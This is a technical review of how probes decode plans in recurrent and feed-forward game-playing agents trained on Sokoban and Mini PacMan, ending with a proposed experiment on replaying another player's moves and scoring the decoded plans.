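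The probes could still read a plan. Their scores rose until about the tenth block for the push labels and about the sixteenth for the walking labels, then fell. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out how to move the boxes and then how the player must move as a result. Similarly, in the DRC's weights, push arrows give rise to walking arrows. The scores may fall because the last blocks only have to choose the next move and no longer need the whole plan.

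The ResNet's plan develops from block to block much as the DRC's does from tick to tick. In one level, the first block's arrows send two boxes to the same target. Later blocks send one of them to a target further away, which leaves the near target for the box that can't reach any other. A network can evidently revise a plan without recurrence, although one pass is not always enough. Bush and colleagues show the ResNet's plans on the first board of four levels, and only two of the four plans would solve their level by the tenth block.

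The representations that the probes read also influence the ResNet's moves. When Bush and colleagues added the probe vectors at four times their normal strength, the agent often took the longer of two routes. The edits worked very well after the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks. This may be because a plan is easiest to redirect while the network is still forming it. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that their own ResNet has a plan representation that affects the agent's moves. In both studies, the labels came from the agent's own play.

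A network without memory can't benefit from thinking steps, since seeing the same board again doesn't change its output. Pacing would be harmful, because a memoryless agent that always takes its most probable move and returns to an earlier board will repeat the same loop until time runs out. If it bumps into a wall, it will keep bumping into it. A DRC can escape in both cases because its hidden state has changed.

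### Repeating layers without remembering

Looped Actor can take extra time without moving. Its layers form a transformer block, the type of network used in language models, and the agent feeds the block's output back into it along with the board. It stops when another loop would hardly change the move probabilities $p_\ell$, or formally when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\ell-1} \,\|\, p_\ell) < \tau,$$

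where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. On Boxoban, the agent solved roughly twice as many levels as a transformer with 16 separate blocks and 16 times as many parameters.

Rusch and colleagues tested for plans without using the agent's own path. They used a solver to find the shortest solutions to 50,000 levels that the agent had not seen in training. They then trained probes to classify a particular push in the solution, such as the next or the sixteenth, as one of 16 combinations of box and direction.

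- For the next push, accuracy rose from 50% after one loop to 75% after 16.
- For the fourth push, it rose from 30% to 45%.
- For the sixteenth push, it rose only from 27% to 30%.

The same kind of probe, applied to the encoded board before any looping, scored 27% on the next push and 16% on the sixteenth. Guessing at random among unblocked pushes would get the next push right 42% of the time. The loops therefore add much information about the next few pushes but little about distant ones.

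The labels come from a solver, so a bad plan can't score well just because the agent carries it out. However, the probes measure how much the network has computed about an optimal solution, which may differ from what the agent will do. If the agent plans a valid solution that is two steps longer than the best one, the probe may be marked wrong even when it reads the plan correctly. Rusch and colleagues did not feed the network any recorded games. The network has no memory, so it would respond to each board in a recording as if that board were the first.

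The number of loops also depends on the position. In games it solved, the agent averaged about 6 loops with one push left and more than 10 with 19 pushes left. In games it failed, there was no clear relation. This may be because the stopping rule only checks whether the move probabilities have settled, and they can settle on a mistake.

### Training with and without memory

A ResNet and the Looped Actor differ from the DRC in more than memory. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, using ConvLSTM networks that run through their layers once per move, without the DRC's repeated ticks. Some networks carried their activations from step to step, while others started every step with empty activations, in both training and testing.

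The table gives the networks' results on 1,000 unfiltered test levels after 50 million training steps. These networks have the largest of three computing budgets. All use roughly the same amount of computation per move, so those with fewer layers use more in each layer.

| Layers | Memory carried over | Memory reset at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
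| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

A one-layer network solves nearly every level with memory and hardly any without it. At the two smaller budgets, one-layer networks with memory solved 86% and 93% of levels, while those without solved 3% to 4%. One pass through a single layer is evidently far too little computation to solve a typical level. The one-layer network with memory must therefore do most of its planning over successive steps, using results from earlier boards.

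With enough layers, a network can do most of this work on the current board. This agrees with the results for Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet. Anokhin and colleagues quote its solve rate as 97.9% after 2 billion steps, compared with 99.3% for DRC(3,3). So on ordinary levels, a network can get enough computation from either memory or depth.

The experiment avoids a weakness of the history-removal test on the DRC's path channels, because the researchers tested each network under the conditions it was trained in. The comparison is still imperfect because resetting an LSTM leaves some of its components without a function. Anokhin and colleagues therefore repeated it with simpler convolutional networks that differed only in whether a connection fed the previous step's final activations into the first layer. The networks with this connection again needed fewer layers.

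Memory seems to have slightly hurt performance with 16 layers. Anokhin and colleagues suggest that deep recurrent networks may be harder to train because their training method tracks an activation's effects for only a limited number of steps.

The researchers also used probes to see how plans developed in networks with memory. The probes predicted the player's future moves, with a threshold set for each network so that about 93% of the predictions were correct. The researchers then compared how many of the player's real future moves the probes predicted in each network. A four-layer network started with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up within a few steps, and the two solved almost the same number of levels. A one-layer network partly closed the gap to an eight-layer one.

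This fits the idea that a shallow network spreads its planning over more steps. However, the agents were playing their own games while the plans caught up, so the result does not separate the effect of extra passes from that of the agent's own moves. The comparison also covers only the 906 levels that all four networks solved. It excludes levels that the shallow networks lost because they moved before their plans were ready, where they would presumably have looked worse.

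None of these networks received a prescribed sequence of boards. If they did, the one-layer network should have the most trouble, because it would need several steps to rebuild a plan while the board kept changing. A deeper network could rebuild more of its plan within a single step. A poor replay result for one recurrent agent would therefore not show that recurrent agents in general are bad at following another player's moves.

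### Nine computations arranged in different ways

DRCs of other shapes also hold plans. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times per move, and a DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once. Both do nine layer computations before a move, the same as DRC(3,3). After 100 million training steps, the results were as follows:

| Measurement | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|
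| Unseen levels solved | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Ticks in those five steps | 45 | 5 |

The researchers labelled boards from each agent's own games and controlled the input only during thinking steps, when they held the board fixed. The probes decoded both walking and push directions from both networks, and each network's decoded plan improved while the board stayed the same.

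In DRC(1,9), the plan improved during thinking steps, but the network solved very few additional levels. Nine ticks per move may already be enough for most of the levels this network can solve, or a single layer may be too limited to correct the remaining mistakes. A rising probe score therefore does not guarantee a useful gain in play.

DRC(9,1) holds its plan in only some of its layers. The probes read push directions well from layers 6 to 8 and walking directions from layers 8 and 9. Edits to a box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that layer 6 determines the box plan and that later layers keep accurate copies of it. A researcher testing whether a foreign board had changed the plan would need to choose the layer carefully, since a copy might be easy to read but have little effect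 on what the agent does next.

In the published examples, DRC(9,1) also took more moves to form a plan than the other two DRCs. A likely reason is that each of its layers updates its memory only once per move, while the single layer in DRC(1,9) can extend its own arrows nine times. If so, how fast a plan grows depends more on the number of ticks than on the number of layers, and a replay at one board per step would leave DRC(9,1) less time to repair its routes.

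Taufeeque and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. A plan can therefore form without repeated ticks, as long as the network can continue the computation on the next board.

### Boards larger than those in training

The DRC's layers are convolutional, so they can process a board of any size, but its output network accepts only the activations of a 10 by 10 board. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output network with small probes that read the next move at every square, and combined the probes' outputs into one move. The replacement has 135 parameters, compared with about 800,000 in the original. On medium levels, it chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time.

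They then tried the altered agent on an outside collection of Sokoban levels, without retraining the layers that hold the plan:

| Size of level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within the original size | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Some of the largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels, so it has learned a way of building routes that does not depend on one board size. The failures are harder to interpret, because the new output's move differed from the original's about a fifth of the time, and large levels may also be harder for other reasons.

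Taufeeque and colleagues found a limit to the agent's planning with a simpler test. They built zig-zag levels, which require few decisions but have a very long route that runs back and forth through a series of alleys. The agent solved these levels on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however many thinking steps it received.

In their path-channel paper, they traced the failure to the fading of arrows along a long route. On a large board, the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. More time doesn't help once the activations have settled. The simplified formula from the analysis of the weights shows why. Suppose that an arrow on a long straight route gets support only from its own previous value, with weight $\alpha$, and from the square behind it, with weight $\beta$. For small activations, the settled values satisfy

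$$a(s) = \alpha\,a(s) + \beta\,a(s-k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a(s) = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\,a(s-k).$$

With illustrative, unmeasured values of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$, each arrow is 75% as strong as the one before it, and only about 6% of the original strength remains after ten squares. Further ticks don't change these strengths. If both weights are 1.2 times as large, each arrow is about 95% as strong as the one before it, and about 58% of the original strength remains after ten squares.

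Taufeeque and colleagues made this change in the real network by multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40 by 40 version of another level, which it had previously solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. The arrows still faded on much larger boards. Scaling only the path-channel kernels worked less well, so the plan-extension kernels seem to depend on other parts of the network.

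Stronger weights should also make old routes harder to remove, as the failure to prune at a factor of 1.4 suggests, so they may be a disadvantage on a changing board. The version scaled by 1.2 should therefore adapt more slowly to another player's moves, although nobody has tested this.

### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a small version of the arcade game. The agent walks through a random 13 by 13 maze and eats food while ghosts chase it. If it eats a power pill, the ghosts flee, and for the next 20 turns the agent can eat them. When it has eaten all the food, the maze fills up again and new ghosts appear.

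The researchers first tried the walking label from Sokoban and found little evidence that the Mini PacMan network represented it. A version that counted only the next 16 steps worked better, probably because of how the games differ. In Sokoban, the player never returns to many squares, and the level ends when the last box is in place. In Mini PacMan, the agent has to cover most of the maze to collect the food, and then do it again. Its next visit to a distant square may be hundreds of steps away, and the direction it moves then may depend on ghosts that haven't appeared yet.

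Even with the 16-step label, the results were less clear than in Sokoban. A 1x1 probe could predict fairly well which squares the agent would visit, and including the neighbouring squares hardly improved its accuracy. Including them helped a great deal when the probe also had to predict the direction. Bush and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may store only which squares the agent will visit, in which case a wider probe can infer the directions from the shape of the path. Or it may store the directions, but spread over neighbouring positions in the grid.

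The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths and developed over several steps, as in Sokoban. The paths often led to a pill or to a ghost that the agent could eat, so their length varied. This may explain the lower probe scores, since a 16-step label cuts off a longer path and includes moves beyond the end of a shorter one. The agent also seemed to change large parts of its plan more actively and to consider several plans at once. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. The evidence consists of probes fitted on about 23,000 steps of play and a handful of pictures.

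Mini PacMan matters here because the agent's move does not determine the whole of the next board. If $q_t$ stands for the ghosts' moves, then

$$x_{t+1} = T(x_t, a_t, q_t).$$

The labels still come from the agent's own games, and the game still executes every move the agent chooses. But some changes on the board have other causes, and the network saw such changes throughout its training, which may be why it readily revises its plans. A DRC trained on Sokoban never had to deal with boxes that moved by themselves. The published examples do not separate revisions that followed a ghost's move from other revisions. Separating them would show how quickly a recurrent network can change its plan when it has learned to expect interference.

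## Replaying moves the agent did not choose

A DRC learns Sokoban only from its own games. No published study appears to have fed a recurrent planning agent a recorded game by another player and scored the plans that probes decode from it. A researcher would only need to show the network the recorded boards in order, ignore the moves it chose, and decode a plan at every step. But the score would be hard to interpret, because it could be low even when the plan was good.

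### One plan, two scores

In this illustrative example, a box stands in an open room at row 2, column 2, and its target is at row 5, column 5. The box needs three pushes right and three down, in any order. The decoded plan is to push it right three times and then down three times, but the player in the recording pushes it right twice, down three times, and right once more. The last column of the table shows the agent's pushes if the experimenter releases it at this point, so that the game stops following the recording and executes the agent's own moves.

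| Row, column | Decoded plan | Rest of the recording | Agent, if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | → | → | → |
| 2, 3 | → | → | → |
| 2, 4 | → | ↓ | → |
| 2, 5 | ↓ | · | ↓ |
| 3, 5 | ↓ | · | ↓ |
| 4, 5 | ↓ | · | ↓ |
| 3, 4 | · | ↓ | · |
| 4, 4 | · | ↓ | · |
| 5, 4 | · | → | · |

The plan scores 33% against the recorded game, which follows two of its six directions, and 100% against the released agent, which follows all six. The board, hidden state and probe are the same in both cases, and only the labels differ.

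The figure also depends on which squares are counted. Over the whole 8 by 8 playing area, the plan agrees with the recording on 57 of 64 squares, or 89%, because most squares have no arrow in either. The F1 scores are 0.95 for "never", 0.67 for "right" and zero for "down", and their average is 0.54.

### Four causes of a low score

In that example, the score is low because the labels describe moves the agent would not have made. The probe could also lower the score, since on foreign boards it might give the wrong arrows even though the network still holds a good plan.

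If the labels and the probe are sound, the problem is in the hidden state, where the plan may be stale, weakened or scrambled. Judging from the weights, a stray step should do less damage than a push off the planned route, but nobody has measured the effect of either.

Suppose that the recording continues. The player makes the two pushes to the right that the agent had also planned, then pushes the box down to row 3, column 4. Suppose also that the agent, if released now, would finish by pushing right, down and down. A probe might decode any of these four plans:

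| Plan | Decoded arrows (row, column) | Arrows that are correct | Agent's pushes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | → (3, 4), ↓ (3, 5), ↓ (4, 5) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Weakened | ↓ (4, 5) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Stale | ↓ (2, 5), ↓ (3, 5), ↓ (4, 5) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Scrambled | ↑ (3, 4), ← (3, 5), ↓ (4, 5) | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The recorded player then pushes down, down and right. No arrow in the table matches those pushes, so a researcher who scored the plans against the recording would give all four zero, including the repaired one.

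The agent's own pushes distinguish the plans better. The weakened plan contains no wrong arrows but misses most of the pushes, which is a reason to report precision and recall separately. The stale plan scores rather well because the old and new routes end on the same two squares, and it lacks only the arrow connecting the box to them. Scoring each square separately barely penalises this gap, so the researcher should also check whether an unbroken chain of arrows leads from each box to a target.

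Comparing the arrows with the plan from before the unexpected push helps identify a stale plan, but some overlap is normal, since the repaired plan also keeps two of the old arrows that are still useful. The arrow at row 2, column 5 is a better sign of staleness than overlap, because the box will no longer cross that square.

### Which future to compare with

The rest of the recording is the easiest standard to use, because the labels already exist. But it measures whether the network predicts the recorded player, and training never rewarded the network for predicting another player. The recording is most useful on levels with only one sensible solution, where the agent and the recorded player should push the boxes the same way. It is least useful when the recorded player loses the level, because a plan that avoided the player's mistake would score badly.

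The agent's own continuation is closer to the original meaning of the labels. Bush and colleagues defined the labels by the network's weights and the boards so far, which after a replay are the recorded boards. To get the labels for step $t$, the experimenter keeps the hidden state $h_t$ and lets the agent choose its own moves until it finishes the level. A recording of 40 moves needs 40 such continuations, one from each board, which takes little computation for a network this small.

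As in free play, a stale plan can still score well if the agent follows it once it can choose its own moves again. If the agent repairs its plan a few steps later, the labels will come from the repaired plan, and the plan decoded at step $t$ will score badly.

The agent's own continuation can also be poor. In one training level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the network tries to put two boxes on the same target. It repeatedly pushes one box onto the target, removes it, and puts the other there. A decoded plan could match this behaviour exactly without solving the level. It is therefore useful to run a separate check, where a program tries to carry out the decoded pushes on the current board and records whether they solve the level. This check doesn't use anyone's future moves.

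To find out how much the recorded history matters, the experimenter can show the agent the same board with an empty hidden state and let it play from there. The two continuations start from

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1},\, x_t) \quad \text{(state kept)}, \qquad h_t^{\text{new}} = F(h_{\text{start}},\, x_t) \quad \text{(state empty)}.$$

The agent with the empty state has had only three ticks to plan, while the other may have had a hundred. Giving the first agent a few thinking steps before its first move would make the comparison fairer. An empty state on a half-finished board also differs somewhat from training, where an empty state always came with the first board of a level.

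If the decoded plan matches both of the agent's continuations but not the recording, the low score probably comes from the labels alone. If it matches only the continuation with the state kept, the history has changed what the agent does. This change may be harmless, since the agent may have committed to one of two good routes. If the agent solves levels less often with the kept state than with an empty one, that would suggest the old plan hinders it. If the decoded plan matches neither continuation, the researcher has to examine the probe and the plan itself.

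*HRM-Agent* (Dang and Rawlinson, 2025) makes a related comparison between an agent that carries its recurrent state from move to move and one that starts each move from a random vector. Both agents walk to a goal through a maze whose doors open and close at random, and both repeat their recurrent computation many times before each move. The simpler maze has four rooms and one closed door, and on each move there is a 5% chance that the game picks again at random which door is closed. Over a ten-step walk, the chance that this happens at least once is about 40% ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$).

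After enough training, the agent reached the goal in about 99% of episodes. On random mazes, the version that kept its state learned efficient routes to the goal sooner in four of five training runs. A carried state evidently need not prevent an agent from adapting when its route closes. However, Dang and Rawlinson trained the two versions separately, the agents saw moving doors throughout training, and the game executed every move they chose. The experiment does not show how a DRC would respond to its first long run of moves it did not choose.

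### Old games and stale memories

Researchers have studied a similar problem in training recurrent agents. Many methods store an agent's past games and repeatedly train on short pieces of them. A recurrent network needs a hidden state at the start of each piece, but its weights have changed since the agent played the game.

Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), compared ways of supplying that state. The simplest was to start from zeros, and another was to store the agent's hidden state with the game and reuse it later. They also tried a warm-up, usually called burn-in, in which the network first runs over earlier observations and training uses only the steps that follow. The pieces were 80 steps long, with a warm-up of up to 40.

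To measure the error, they compared the current network's estimates of the value of each action from two hidden states. One was the state $\hat h$ that the network computed during training, and the other was the state $h$ from the original game:

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\lVert q(\hat h) - q(h) \rVert}{\lvert q_{\max} \rvert}.$$

Here $q$ gives the estimated values under the current weights, and $q_{\max}$ is the largest of these estimates in the piece. The same output weights are applied to both states, so the measure isolates differences in memory.

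Starting from zeros gave a considerably larger error than starting from stored states. The error shrank by the end of the piece, after the network had seen more observations, but was still larger than with stored states. A warm-up alone reduced the error at the beginning of the piece but made little difference at the end. Using stored states and a warm-up together gave the most consistent improvement.

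The warm-up takes a lot of computation. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists the original settings as 64 pieces per update, each with 80 steps for training and 40 for warm-up, so a third of the observations the network processes serve only to prepare its hidden state. The paper's method stores fixed summaries of past images, which lets the agent run through 160 earlier steps for every update with little computation. On five Atari games, adding stored states or a further warm-up of 80 steps had little effect on the scores. A history of 160 steps was apparently long enough for those games, although a game score doesn't measure how accurate the hidden state is.

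Results on Atari may be a poor guide to Sokoban. In their review of this work in *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that starting the recurrent state from zeros did well on Atari, where the screen shows nearly everything the agent needs, but kept networks from learning long-term dependencies in DMLab, a set of tasks that depend more on memory. A Sokoban board also shows everything, but a zero state could still do harm because the DRC relies on its memory to store partly finished plans.

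How long a warm-up needs to be depends on how fast the network forgets its starting state. Schiller, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance*, studied this for networks that model or forecast time series. Their networks start from zeros on each piece of $N$ steps, and the training loss leaves out the first $m$ outputs:

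$$L = \frac{1}{N-m} \sum_{j=m+1}^{N} \lVert y_j - y_j^{\text{true}} \rVert^2.$$

Schiller and colleagues proved bounds on how much performance this training method loses, and the bounds depend on $m$ and the rate of forgetting. In some of their tests, a well-chosen $m$ reduced prediction error by more than 60%.

As a rough illustration, suppose that once the network receives the same boards from two different hidden states, the difference between the states is multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ at every step. The difference falls below 5% of its initial size after five steps if $\lambda = 0.5$ and after 14 steps if $\lambda = 0.8$. Fourteen steps is nearly half the length of a typical easy solution. The difference might also never disappear. On a level with two equally good routes, different histories could commit the network to different routes, and each plan could then persist even when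 the boards are the same.

### Changed weights and foreign moves

In these training methods, the stored state becomes stale because the weights have changed. The agent usually made the moves itself, using an older version of the network. In a foreign replay, the moves come from someone else but the weights stay the same, so running the network over the whole recording again would produce the same hidden state. A plan in that state can be stale only in the sense that it no longer fits the board.

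Han and Qu (2026), in *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*, show how large the effect of changed weights can be. They studied a time-series model that stores a hidden state for each sequence during training but has to compute it from zeros afterwards. The stored and recomputed states differed considerably, much of it because the training program had saved the states with the last weights and then reloaded earlier, better-scoring weights. When Han and Qu used the last weights for both, the average distance between the two collections of states fell by 90% to 91%.

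Han and Qu fitted a new linear probe to each collection, and the two probes explained almost the same share of the variance. In one training run, the share was 0.904 with the mismatched weights and 0.908 with the matched ones, and in the other it was 0.876 and 0.878. A good score from a refitted probe therefore doesn't show that the hidden states are the same. In a Sokoban replay, a refitted probe could recover the plan from activations that had changed a great deal, even if the original probe failed on them.

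Replaying the recorded boards through a DRC is enough to recover its hidden states. Recovering hidden states is harder for the language model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which feeds its last internal state back in along with each new token (a word or part of a word). The saved text doesn't contain those states, so one ordinary pass over it does not recover them, but three passes nearly did. On four mathematics answers averaging 420 tokens, the rebuilt state gave the same most likely next token as the original at 99.88% of positions.

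Wang and colleagues also discuss how their model could process text that another model wrote. Reusing the other model's internal states would save time but introduce errors wherever the two models' states differed. They did not test this. Similarly, if another network played the recorded Sokoban game, its hidden states may help explain its own moves, but the agent under study has to process the boards itself.

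Although a warm-up can't correct a foreign history, it can help to measure how long that history matters. Let the network start with an empty state $k$ boards before the current one:

$$\hat h_t^{(k)} = F(\ldots F(F(h_{\text{start}},\, x_{t-k}),\, x_{t-k+1}) \ldots,\, x_t).$$

Setting $k = 0$ gives the empty state from the previous comparison, and $k = t$ gives the state after the whole recording. A researcher can increase $k$ one board at a time to find when the decoded plan stops changing. If it no longer changes after $k = 5$, boards from ten steps ago have little influence. If an outdated route appears only when the warm-up includes boards from before the unexpected push, the network is probably carrying an old plan.

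*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the more pessimistic possibility that unfamiliar observations could permanently damage an agent's hidden state unless it is reset occasionally, and calls this effect understudied. A Sokoban agent's hidden state is reset at the start of every level, so the damage could last for the rest of a level at most. That would still matter in a replay. Giving the agent some thinking steps after the moves it did not choose would show whether the network can recover sooner.

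Ramrakhya and colleagues studied the opposite mismatch. They trained a recurrent agent to find objects in simulated houses by replaying human demonstrations, so it learned from the results of human moves but later had to act on the results of its own. After 20,000 demonstrations, it succeeded in 52.0% of searches, and further reinforcement learning on its own moves raised this to 61.9%. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than from removing the mismatch. The result still suggests training a second DRC on Sokoban with occasional stretches of moves it is forced to make, and comparing it with an ordinary DRC. If only the second network kept good plans during a replay, unfamiliarity with such moves would be a likelier explanation for the ordinary DRC's failure than a limit of the architecture.

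### An experiment that separates the causes

The experiment should begin by recording the agent's own games, playing the boards back through the same network, and checking that the hidden states match. Otherwise, an error in the replay code could look like a damaged plan. Han and Qu used a similar check and found that, at the first position where the states should agree, the distance was about 0.000005 with the right weights and about 0.1 with the wrong ones.

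The main comparison would use the same board after two histories. The agent plays to some board, and a search program finds a different sequence of moves, of the same length, from the same start to that board. Pushing two boxes in the opposite order may be enough to produce one. The network runs for the same number of ticks and ends on the same board in both cases, so any difference between the decoded plans must come from the earlier boards. The histories can still differ in how much useful planning time the network had, for example if one left a box on an unhelpful square until the last moment.

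The researcher should compare the hidden states in pairs, board by board, because two collections of states can look similar overall while the individual states in them still differ. When Han and Qu matched the weights, the distance between the two collections fell by about 90%, but the typical error for an individual item fell only from 0.36 to 0.14 in one run and from 0.43 to 0.16 in the other.

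A second set of replays would control how far the recording departs from the agent's own path. The agent plays normally up to some board, and the recording then takes over for $k$ moves, with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The length alone is a poor measure of how foreign the moves are, because the agent may have chosen many of them too. A better measure is the average surprise,

$$S = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \log p(b_{t+i} \mid h_{t+i}),$$

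where $p$ is the probability that the agent gave to the recorded move $b$. The researcher should also separate steps that touch no box, planned pushes in a different order, and pushes off the planned route. Boards that the recorded player has made unsolvable need a separate group, since no plan can solve them.

Several controls would then help to explain a fall in the score:

- Holding the board still for the same $k$ steps gives the network the same number of ticks without any foreign moves. If the score falls as much there, the moves are not responsible.
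- A slower replay, with a few thinking steps after each recorded move, shows whether the network could repair its plan if it had more time.
- A ResNet has no memory, so if its score also falls on foreign boards, those boards are unfamiliar or simply harder.

The two networks' drops in score can also be compared directly. In an invented example, if the DRC's score fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and the ResNet's from 0.85 to 0.75, the DRC's drop would be 0.20 larger. This difference would be only a rough estimate of the effect of memory, because the networks also differ in other ways. Running the DRC with an empty state on every board would be a useful second control, since it keeps the same weights.

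To test the probe, the researcher would fit a new one to hidden states from the replays. Its labels should come from the agent's continuations, because a probe fitted to the recorded moves might learn to predict the recorded player. All the steps from one level should go into either the fitting data or the test data. Han and Qu did not separate their data this strictly, so they treat their probe results only as a basic check. The researcher also needs a new baseline probe that reads the raw board.

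A good score from the new probe would show that the activations still contain the information, but the network might be unable to use it. The network's layers still have their old weights, and if foreign boards have changed the activations too much for the old probe, they may also have changed them too much for the layers that choose the next move. The solve rate after release helps show whether the network can still use the information. Reading the path channels directly, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, would give another check that does not depend on fitting a probe.

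Finally, the experimenter would stop the replay, hold the last board for up to about 16 thinking steps, and decode the plan after every tick. Much longer waits can make plans worse even after ordinary play. The agent would then try to finish the level, in a separate run for each waiting time. The experimenter should repeat the measurements on many levels. With 1,000 levels, a solve rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

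The causes should give different results:

| Cause of the low score | Labels from the agent's continuation | New probe fitted to replays | After several thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Score returns to normal | No further gain | Little change |
| Probe does not transfer | Still low | Score returns to normal | May rise as activations settle |
| Stale plan | Varies, since the agent may follow the old plan | Old arrows still visible | Rises if old arrows fade |
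| Weakened or scrambled plan | Probably low | Still low | Rises if the network rebuilds the plan |

The new probe is needed to tell whether the old probe failed or the plan was damaged, because thinking steps alone can't distinguish the two. If some activations respond to a mismatch between the plan and the board, they may settle while the board stays still, and the old probe will then improve even if the plan was intact all along.

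The drop probably has more than one cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the macro F1 is 0.85 on the agent's own path and 0.40 against a foreign recording. Scoring against the agent's own continuation raises it to 0.65, a new probe raises it to 0.75, and six thinking steps raise it to 0.82. The labels would then account for more than half of the original drop, and only about 0.10 would remain to be explained by the plan. Most of that 0.10 would be temporary, since the six thinking steps recover 0.07 of it.
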